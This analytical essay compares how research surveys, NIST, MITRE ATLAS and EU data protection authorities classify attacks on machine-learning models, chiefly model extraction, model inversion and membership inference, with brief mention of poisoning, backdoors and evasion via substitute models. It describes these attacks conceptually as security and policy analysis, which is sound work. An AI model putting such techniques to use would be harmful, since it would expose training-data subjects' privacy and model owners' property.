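One way to classify attacks is by whether they target confidentiality, integrity or availability. Integrity and availability have roughly their usual meanings. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model's structure, its parameters or the data used to train it. This includes model theft, which the 2011 privacy category did not cover.

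Papernot and colleagues also classify attacks by stage. During training, an attacker may read the data, add to it, change it or tamper with the training algorithm. For inference, when the trained model answers queries, they rank attackers by strength. The weakest can reach the model only through the system around it, for instance by holding an altered picture up to a camera. A stronger attacker can query the model directly. The strongest know its architecture, its parameters or both.

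They borrowed the term "oracle" from cryptography for a model that an attacker can query directly with any input he chooses. They noted that prediction services offer this kind of access, and proposed comparing attacks by the number of queries and by how much each answer reveals. The Berkeley scheme, by contrast, classifies every attacker who doesn't interfere with training as exploratory.

Papernot and colleagues draw a less clear line between black-box and white-box attacks. By their definitions, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model, and any information about its architecture makes an attack white-box. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression would then be white-box, because the attacker has to know the type of model being copied, but they list it as black-box.

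### Where the three attacks went

The survey's table of attacks at inference has two main headings, "Integrity" and "Privacy". Under privacy there are three columns, and each of the new attacks is in a different one:

- Membership inference is in the column "membership".
- Model inversion is in the column "training data extraction". The 2016 version listed the warfarin study there, and the 2018 version added the paper on survey answers and faces. In both versions the column also holds the white-box attack by Ateniese and colleagues, which infers what kind of data trained a model.
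- The attacks on Amazon and BigML are in the column "model extraction".

All three are in the black-box rows. This is only partly correct for the 2015 inversion paper, because its most precise attack on survey answers and most of its work on faces required white-box access.

"Training data extraction" is also an odd name for model inversion, given what Papernot and colleagues wrote. They cited McSherry's criticism and thought it unclear whether the warfarin attack had inferred the gene from the model or from the strong correlation between gene and dose. They also agreed with the objection that the reconstructed faces were only averages. Elsewhere in the paper, they listed a separate risk that an attacker could use a model to fill in the missing parts of a partly known input. This risk has no column, although it describes the warfarin and survey attacks exactly.

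(Their summary of membership inference contains a mistake. It has the shadow models decide who is a member, whereas shadow models only imitate the target and a separate attack model makes the decision.)

### What changed between 2016 and 2018

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues added privacy as a fourth goal to the traditional three of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but they treated confidentiality almost entirely as part of privacy. A few lines later they listed only three risks (integrity, availability and privacy), and their section headings mentioned only privacy.

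The published version, *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), separates confidentiality from privacy according to who distrusts whom. A new section describes four kinds of actor: the owners or trustees of the data, the providers who build the system, its consumers, and outsiders. Each may be trusted, partly trusted or untrusted. A model's owner who distrusts the consumers wants confidentiality for the model. Consumers who distrust the owner want confidentiality for the data they send in, and if they distrust one another, they want privacy.

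Suppose a hospital sends patients' readings to a sepsis model run by a cloud company. The company may worry that the hospital will copy the model, and the hospital may worry that the company will see the readings. Encryption that lets a model compute on data without decrypting it is very slow, and it helps with the hospital's worry but not the company's. The 2016 version had no clear way to express this difference.

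The list of actors does not include the patients. The hospital can act as trustee of their data, but its interests may differ from theirs, for example if it wants to sell access to a model trained on their records. The 2018 table also still lists model extraction under the old heading "Privacy", although the text treats it as an attack on confidentiality.

The 2018 version dropped a theorem. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues had considered a family of models, such as all linear classifiers, whose best member has an average loss of L on ordinary inputs. They called an attack α-effective if the attacker can change the mix of inputs so that even the member best suited to the new mix has a loss of L + α. If such an attacker turns up with probability q, the expected loss of any model in the family is at least

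(1 − q) × L + q × (L + α) = L + qα

If the ordinary error rate is 4%, α is 20 percentage points and the chance of an attack is 10%, no model in the family can have an average error rate below 6%. A richer family of models can do better if there is enough data to train it without overfitting.

The theorem covers only attacks that cause errors. The model's loss does not increase when a customer copies it or learns who was in the training data. The 2016 survey's conclusion nevertheless presented the result as a tension between accuracy and "security or privacy", which was more than the proof supported.

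The 2018 survey concludes instead that protecting privacy requires knowing how much a model changes when its training data changes, and that protecting integrity requires controlling how much its answers change when the input does. Sensitivity connects privacy to integrity, but it leaves out extraction. For example, a model with all its weights set to zero, described by Tramèr and colleagues, is very easy to copy even though it isn't sensitive to anything.

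### The Cagliari framework

Biggio had been working on classifications for some years. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) restated the Berkeley axes with privacy included, and described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They listed feedback from the classifier as one of five things an attacker might have. Their example of a targeted privacy violation was an attacker who queries a biometric system and uses the labels to infer an enrolled person's biometric trait in as few queries as possible. The paper appeared in April 2014, some months before the warfarin study.

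*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives privacy attacks their own section and describes the harm as a breach of the training data's confidentiality. As in the 2011 paper, most of the section is about differential privacy as a defence. Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein were co-authors of both papers.

The later survey, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), keeps the three-part description. The attacker's goal includes the type of violation, whether he is after particular targets, and whether he wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. A privacy violation means obtaining private information about the system, its users or its data by reverse-engineering the learning algorithm. This definition covers patients because it includes data as well as users.

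The attacker's knowledge has four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four. One with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and trains a substitute model on similar data. The third level is called "zero knowledge", but Biggio and Roli objected to the name because even this attacker knows something. For example, someone who attacks an image classifier for animals knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training data consisted of animal pictures.

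Feedback from queries now appears only in the descriptions of the limited-knowledge and zero-knowledge attackers, and is no longer on the list of things an attacker may know. Capability means the power to change data, either the training data or only the inputs to the finished model ("test data"), within the limits of the application. A virus writer, for instance, can't delete the code that does the damage.

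Biggio and Roli summed up the main attacks by capability and goal:

| What the attacker controls | Integrity | Availability | Privacy/confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | None listed | Model extraction and model inversion |
| Training data | Poisoning that allows later intrusions, such as backdoors | Poisoning that causes as many errors as possible | None listed |

Membership inference is missing, and the paper by Shokri and colleagues is not among the survey's 125 references. Biggio and Roli wrote that they would not cover privacy attacks thoroughly, so they probably left it out for reasons of scope. The attack fits easily beside model inversion and model extraction, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, placed it there in its adaptation of the table.

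Both empty cells could have had entries. The Berkeley group had given an example of an exploratory availability attack, in which a spammer causes a victim to be overwhelmed by bounced mail. Huang and colleagues had also described an attacker who adds training records to expose other people's records. Papernot and colleagues had left out secrecy during training too, because they considered it an ordinary problem of who can get into the computer.

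Experiments later filled the second of these gaps. *Truth Serum* (2022) describes attackers who tamper with less than 0.1% of the training data to improve membership inference, attribute inference and data extraction. The records that had been safest before the tampering were the most affected. A cruder, untargeted version cut the error rate of membership inference by a factor of eight. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning co-written by Biggio and Roli, listed privacy violation as a possible goal. But it still defined poisoning as an attack that makes a model perform worse, which the attack in *Truth Serum* doesn't have to do.

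### What existed before 2014

Biggio and Roli traced adversarial machine learning to work on spam filters in 2004 and 2005. They wanted to correct the belief that it began in 2014, when researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool deep networks. Their own group had used gradients to evade neural networks in 2013, so they took part in the history they describe. Their timeline covers only evasion.

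For attacks on secrecy, they gave a shorter history by citing earlier work. They treated model inversion as another name for hill climbing, which researchers had used against biometric systems since at least 2005. The attacker submits an invented face or fingerprint, changes it slightly and keeps the changes that raise the match score. If the search succeeds, the result is close to what the system has stored. The face attack of 2015 worked in much the same way, except that a classifier stores weights rather than a face to compare with.

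The comparison goes further than Biggio and Roli took it. They wrote evasion as an optimization problem. To get an image x taken for a chosen class k, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that maximizes

f_k(x′) − (the highest score of any other class), with d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

where f_k is the score for class k and d_max limits how far the image may change. Without the limit, and with a black image as the starting point, this is nearly the search that recovered faces. An evader wants the model to see someone who isn't in the picture, while an inverter wants a picture of the person the model has learned. Membership inference can't be written this way, because the attacker already has the record and doesn't search for an input.

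The idea of secrecy fits their section on defences less well. Under "security by obscurity", they discussed differentially private training as a possible protection against inversion, along with hiding or randomizing a classifier's answers. Differential privacy doesn't depend on obscurity, since its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method except the random numbers.

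### One attack in three classifications

The attack on the steak survey shows how the classifications differ. The attacker has a BigML account, knows most of a respondent's answers, and uses a decision tree to guess whether that person has cheated on a partner.

| | Berkeley group, 2011 | Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | Biggio and Roli, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Exploratory | Inference | Exploratory, through test data |
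| Goal | Privacy | Privacy, as training data extraction | Privacy/confidentiality, as model inversion |
| Targeted? | Yes | Not part of the table | Yes, if the term applies |
| Access or knowledge | Not part of the scheme | Black-box | Limited for the black-box version, unclear for the white-box one |

Only Papernot and colleagues distinguish the attacker with query access in their table, though they don't separate attackers who want one person's secret from those who want everyone's.

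Biggio and Roli describe the attacker in the most detail, but they designed their description for attackers who cause errors. They define a targeted attack as one that aims to have particular samples misclassified, and this attacker doesn't want the tree to make a mistake. "Hill climbing" doesn't fit either, since he only tries "yes" and "no". In the white-box version, he knows the features, the algorithm and the parameters but not the training data. Perfect knowledge would include that data, which would leave him nothing to find out. Their scheme allows other combinations of knowledge, but they didn't name one for this case.

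None of the three accounts for whether the victim's record was in the model's training data, although this made a large difference to the attack's precision. They also don't account for how much the attacker must already know about the victim, which determines whether a stranger could carry out the attack or only someone close to the victim, such as a spouse.

### Whether privacy is part of confidentiality

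Later classifications call the category either confidentiality or privacy. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) labels inversion and membership inference as failures of confidentiality, and *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) puts model stealing under confidentiality as well. *FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment method, lists model extraction under privacy. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) describes extraction as strictly a threat to the model's confidentiality, but includes it among privacy attacks because other researchers do and because a copy of the model can help with inversion and membership inference.

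Confidentiality can be breached without a loss of privacy, and privacy can be lost without a breach of confidentiality. If a BigML user sells a decision tree as a "White Box", the buyer breaches no confidentiality by reading it but may learn a respondent's secret. If someone copies a model trained entirely on public weather records, the owner loses a secret without anyone losing privacy. The warfarin patients outside the training data are a harder case, because the model contained none of their confidential data and it is disputed whether they lost any privacy.

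Separate categories are more useful to someone choosing a defence. Differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction, so a company that uses it may wrongly believe it has dealt with extraction if the attack is listed under "privacy attacks". The attacks also differ in whose permission matters, because an owner can give a model away but can't waive the privacy of the people whose records trained it.

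### Copies made to prepare evasion

Papernot and colleagues put the attack on MetaMind under integrity and the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues under privacy. In both, the attacker sends queries and can use the returned labels to train a copy of the model. The attacks differ in what the attacker does next, which a provider who sees only the queries can't know. Tramèr and colleagues had themselves named evasion as one of three reasons to steal a model. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also lists easier evasion as a harm from extraction, along with lost income and exposure of the training data.

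Biggio and Roli list copying a model as a goal in their table, but their description of the attacker treats it as a way to gain knowledge, since someone who doesn't know the parameters can use the classifier's answers to train a better substitute. The second description suits the spammer of 2005, who had no use for the weights after his message got through. It works less well for an attacker who uses his copy to evade a fraud detector and then sells the copy.

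Counting the two steps separately would avoid this problem. Copying the model would breach its confidentiality, whatever the purpose, and the evasion that followed would be a separate attack on integrity. But every answer a model gives reveals something about it, so this approach needs a rule for when a substitute is good enough to count as stolen. The substitute that began with trackpad drawings was good enough to fool MetaMind's model, but it read digits too poorly for many people to have paid to use it.

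## How NIST, MITRE and European data protection authorities placed the attacks

NIST, the US standards institute, has classified the attacks twice. The second time, it reversed its view of whether privacy is part of confidentiality or confidentiality is part of privacy. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists the attacks in a public catalogue of threats to AI. European data protection authorities care about the attacks because a model they work on may itself count as personal data.

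### The "oracle" attacks of 2019

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) merged more than a dozen papers, including the two surveys from 2018, into one scheme. NIST published it as draft NISTIR 8269. Elham Tabassi worked at NIST and her four co-authors at MITRE.

Tabassi and colleagues gave attacks, defences and consequences separate branches in their scheme. Earlier classifications had treated the harm as part of the attacker's intent. They separated harm from intent because the harm also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. For example, a spammer who copies a filter to get past it exposes the owner's model, even if he has no further use for it.

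In an oracle attack, the attacker sends inputs through a model's programming interface, observes the outputs, and uses them to learn about the model or its training data. Tabassi and colleagues listed three kinds: extraction, inversion and membership inference. All three use queries, but the attacker learns something different in each.

The draft classifies oracle attacks inconsistently. The outline lists them as a type of evasion, but the text describes them as an alternative to evasion. The outline also uses "oracle" for a kind of black-box knowledge, so the word refers both to an attack and to what the attacker knows.

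Tabassi and colleagues kept the traditional goals of integrity, availability and confidentiality in classifying the consequences of attacks. An attacker violates confidentiality by extracting or inferring usable information about the model or the data. If that information is personal, the attacker also violates privacy. Copying a model trained on weather records therefore violates only confidentiality. Finding out that a patient's record was in a hospital's training data violates privacy as well.

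Under the draft, building a substitute model also violates confidentiality, even if the attacker only wants to use it to prepare an evasion attack. That would include the attack on MetaMind, though the draft sets no standard for how good a substitute must be.

The main text and the glossary define a privacy violation differently. In the main text, it can concern people whether or not their records were in the training data, which seems to cover the 853 warfarin patients in the validation set. The glossary restricts it to people in the training data, which excludes those patients. The main text also wrongly describes membership inference as determining whether a record comes from the same distribution as the training data, though a later passage describes it correctly. A hospital's other patients come from the same distribution as those whose records trained its model, and the attack aims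 to tell the two groups apart.

MITRE used the scheme in its own report, *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), which treated "inversion attack" as another name for the whole oracle group and limited privacy violations to personal information from the training inputs. *Odyssey* also matched confidentiality violations to "read data", the term for unauthorized disclosure of content in a standard list of software weaknesses. That term fits an intruder who opens patient files better than a customer who pays for 41 predictions and uses them to solve for the model's weights.

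### Privacy becomes the main category

NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a new one, NIST AI 100-2. NIST (2023) named the traditional goals as availability, integrity and confidentiality, but used "privacy compromise" instead of confidentiality without explaining why. It divided privacy attacks into those on data and those on the model, and placed model extraction in the second group. NIST published the final version in January 2024.

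The newest edition is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) and shares its main title, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with the 2011 paper that introduced the privacy category. NIST's web page for the edition names no successor. For predictive models, which return labels or numbers and not text or images, the index lists four attacks under privacy:

- model extraction (NISTAML.031)
- reconstruction (NISTAML.032)
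- membership inference (NISTAML.033)
- property inference, such as the 2013 attack on speech recognisers (NISTAML.034)

Vassilev and colleagues give model inversion no entry of its own. They discuss it under reconstruction, explaining that it produces a representative of a class and can't directly reconstruct the training data. They therefore accept the objection that Shokri and colleagues raised in 2016, but the category's name still suggests that the attack reconstructs data. The same section covers attribute inference, their term for guessing a gene or a survey answer. They added it to the list of attackers' objectives in the 2025 edition but didn't give it a number.

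This edition also explains the switch from "confidentiality" to "privacy". Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is more common in computer security, but say that researchers in adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" for attacks on both the model and the data. A footnote adds that in model extraction, a privacy violation means the loss of confidential information about the model.

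NIST lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the test data, the model and the source code, a fifth concerns limits on the attacker's control of training labels, and the sixth is query access. The Cagliari framework grouped people who only query a model with people who alter images to fool it, under control of test data. NIST separates the two, so a customer who queries a model through an ordinary account falls under query access.

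NIST (2024) defined query access as the ability to send queries to a model managed by a cloud provider and receive labels or confidence scores, and stated that all privacy attacks use it. Vassilev and colleagues later kept the cloud service only as an example, so the definition now also covers a model that a hospital runs on its own website. They also limited the claim about privacy attacks to those that don't require knowledge of the training data, architecture or parameters. This correction was necessary because the 2013 attack on speech recognisers and the attacks on the larger face networks required access to the model's internals.

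The six capabilities don't cover every form of extraction. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who recovered simple neural networks from the hardware's electromagnetic signals, but none of the capabilities includes measuring those signals. Vassilev and colleagues also write that exact extraction has been proved impossible, which may hold for neural networks but not for the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues copied.

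NIST also uses its categories of attacker knowledge inconsistently. It defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything, including the training data. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless describe white-box membership inference, which an attacker who already has the training data doesn't need. By their own definitions, these attacks are gray-box, because the attacker may know the model and its parameters but not the data. The attack on a decision tree downloaded from BigML, for which Biggio and Roli had no name, is also gray-box.

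The numbers in the index are also new in 2025. In a presentation of the edition, Vassilev explained that they allow precise references to attacks and make it easier for companies to build products that check compliance. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on page x, where the index begins, but its web page didn't say what the error was. The index lists four attacks under "Privacy Compromises" without separating attacks on data from attacks on the model. A company using it as a checklist could wrongly mark all four as covered after adopting differential privacy. Vassilev and colleagues warn that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, and that several studies found it ineffective against property inference.

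### Tactics and techniques in ATLAS

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), is organized by tactics, which are an attacker's goals at different stages of an attack, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics.

One of the tactics is gaining access to a model. MITRE's definition of access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to being present where its data is collected, for instance in front of a camera. Between these are public programming interfaces and products that use a model. The technique "AI Model Inference API Access" covers legitimate access, so opening an account and paying for predictions can be a step in an attack.

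MITRE classes all three attacks as forms of a single technique, "Exfiltration via AI Inference API". Exfiltration usually means breaking into a network and getting stolen data out, and MITRE's description of the tactic still mentions hidden communication channels and limits on the size of transmissions. A customer of a prediction service doesn't have to break in, because the service sends him the information. MITRE lists stealing a model's files by hacking as a separate technique.

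MITRE defines inversion and extraction more narrowly than the attacks known by those names, and membership inference more widely. It describes inversion as exploiting confidence scores, which leaves out the warfarin attack and the later attacks that use only labels. It describes extraction as training a new model on the target model's outputs, which covers retraining and distillation but not solving equations for the weights. Its entry for membership inference includes inferring general characteristics of the training data, which NIST lists separately as property inference.

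ATLAS classifies a copy of a model by its purpose. It lists copying a model to prepare another attack as a separate technique, "Create Proxy AI Model". The substitute for MetaMind's classifier would be a proxy, while a copy made to avoid fees would count as exfiltration, even if the attacker used the same queries for both.

| | NIST draft, 2019 | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Oracle attack on confidentiality, and on privacy if the data is personal | Privacy, under reconstruction | Exfiltration ("Feasible") |
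| Membership inference | Oracle attack on confidentiality, and on privacy if the data is personal | Privacy | Exfiltration ("Feasible") |
| Model extraction | Oracle attack on confidentiality | Privacy | Exfiltration, for intellectual property theft ("Realized") |

The words in quotation marks are maturity ratings. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) announced a filter that sorts techniques by this rating, so that defenders can tell emerging threats from mature ones. "Realized" means attackers have used the technique in real incidents. Of the three attacks, only extraction has that rating.

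The ratings are a poor guide to how often the other two attacks happen. Membership inference can easily go unnoticed, and the attacker has no reason to announce the result. A company that loses customers to a copy of its model is more likely to find out. Filtering out everything below "Realized" would therefore hide the two attacks that harm patients, while still showing model extraction, which harms the model's owner.

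MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences. Its page on *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* repeats the technique's definition but doesn't yet link it to any defence.

### When a model is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. Companies have usually regarded a trained model as their intellectual property and the records used to train it as personal data.

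Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards questioned this division in their 2018 article *Algorithms that Remember*. They argued that inversion and membership inference show that training is not a one-way process, so the law could classify some models as personal data. People in the training data might then have rights over the model itself, such as having their data erased from it, and a company would need a legal basis for keeping or selling it. The argument was partly a thought experiment to find out whether such rights would be useful.

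European data protection authorities were slow to agree on whether large language models store personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority argued in a discussion paper that they do not. The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, for an opinion that would apply across the EU. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*.

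In *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, Varytimidou quotes the opinion's central finding that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". The Board meant that some of these models are anonymous and others aren't, and that authorities must decide case by case.

In webinar slides, the EDPB (2025) gave two conditions for a model to be anonymous. It must be very unlikely that anyone can directly extract personal data used to create the model, or obtain such data by querying it. These conditions correspond roughly to white-box and black-box access. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* describes the required likelihood as "insignificant", taking into account methods such as membership inference and inversion.

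A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to support the claim. Fox Rothschild's *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024) lists what authorities should consider when they assess the claim, including how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether it reduced overfitting or used differential privacy, and what it did to keep personal data out of the model's answers. The developer should also test the model against well-known current attacks, such as attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction, "regurgitation" (repeating training data), and membership inference, which Shokri and colleagues tried out on shopping records in 2016.

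The test protects people whose data went into the model better than others, because both conditions concern that data. Read literally, the conditions cover at most the 3-point gap between training patients and others in the warfarin study, but not the much larger part of the attacker's gain that came from a general fact about genes and doses. Critics of model inversion take a similar position.

An older standard might be stricter. Slaughter and May's *AI Development Meets GDPR* links the assessment to a 2014 opinion by the Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. Under that opinion, data is anonymous if nobody can use it to single a person out, link records about the same person or infer something about a person. A good dosing model lets people infer a patient's genotype, so it could fail the inference test even if it revealed nothing about who was in the training data.

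The term "insignificant" also sets no numerical limit, and developers can choose tests that make a model look safe, for example by measuring only average accuracy or trying only attacks that use confidence scores. Using differential privacy doesn't guarantee that the risk is insignificant, because a developer can set a very large ε. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61. At that value, the formula for differential privacy allows one person's record to make a published result up to 330 million times as likely.

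They recommend audits in addition to the mathematics. In one kind of audit, the developer adds made-up, easily recognizable records to the training data and measures how clearly they show up in the model's answers. An audit can prove that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but it can't rule out that a better attack would reveal more.

Hintze Law's *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* notes that authorities should by default examine claims of anonymity thoroughly and check for evidence that nobody can extract the training data. It also says that researchers are still working on these questions, and that national authorities will probably apply the heavily qualified guidance differently.

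In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in EDPS v SRB that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone. The case concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, not a model. If courts reason about models in the same way, a face recognition model with numbered classes could be personal data for a company that has the matching names and anonymous for one that doesn't. But the second company could still reconstruct the faces, and a face can identify someone without a name.

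### Whose problem is a stolen model?

The European data protection authorities' list of attacks focuses on people and doesn't clearly include copying a model. It does include "exfiltration", which in MITRE's ATLAS would cover copying. According to Slaughter and May's summary, however, authorities should assess the likelihood of "model extraction and data extraction" together.

Grouping these attacks makes practical sense. The attacker uses the same account and the same queries, so the provider can watch for all of them in the same place. A copy can also expose the training data, as the copied face model did. Vassilev and colleagues likewise write that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, and conclude that preventing it can prevent those too.

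The argument for separating extraction from the other two attacks is that the victims and the losses differ. A company can decide that the income it loses to a copy of its model is too small to worry about, but it can't decide for the patients in the training data that their loss of privacy is too small. MITRE accommodates both views by grouping the attacks under one technique but linking extraction to intellectual property theft and the other two to privacy. The 2019 draft similarly had a separate branch for consequences.

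Suppose a hospital trains a sepsis model on its patients' records and a cloud company hosts it. If the hospital treats extraction as a privacy attack, its data protection officer will probably handle it and ask about consent, unnecessary data and differential privacy. None of these stops a competitor from copying the model. If the hospital treats extraction as a commercial matter, the staff responsible for contracts and computer security will handle it. They can forbid copying in the terms of use, limit queries and look for suspicious customers, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined, well-resourced attackers can get around such technical limits. They might also decide that the model isn't worth protecting, without realizing that a copy would make the patients' data easier to attack.

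Either way, the hospital depends on the cloud company, which receives the queries and may control how precise the scores are. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so the company has no obligation to follow it, whatever NIST calls the attack. The GDPR legally requires both the organization that decides how to use personal data and any company that processes the data on its behalf to keep that data secure. If the sepsis model counts as personal data, the cloud company must help protect it from copying. If the model is anonymous, the company's duties depend mainly on its contract with the hospital.
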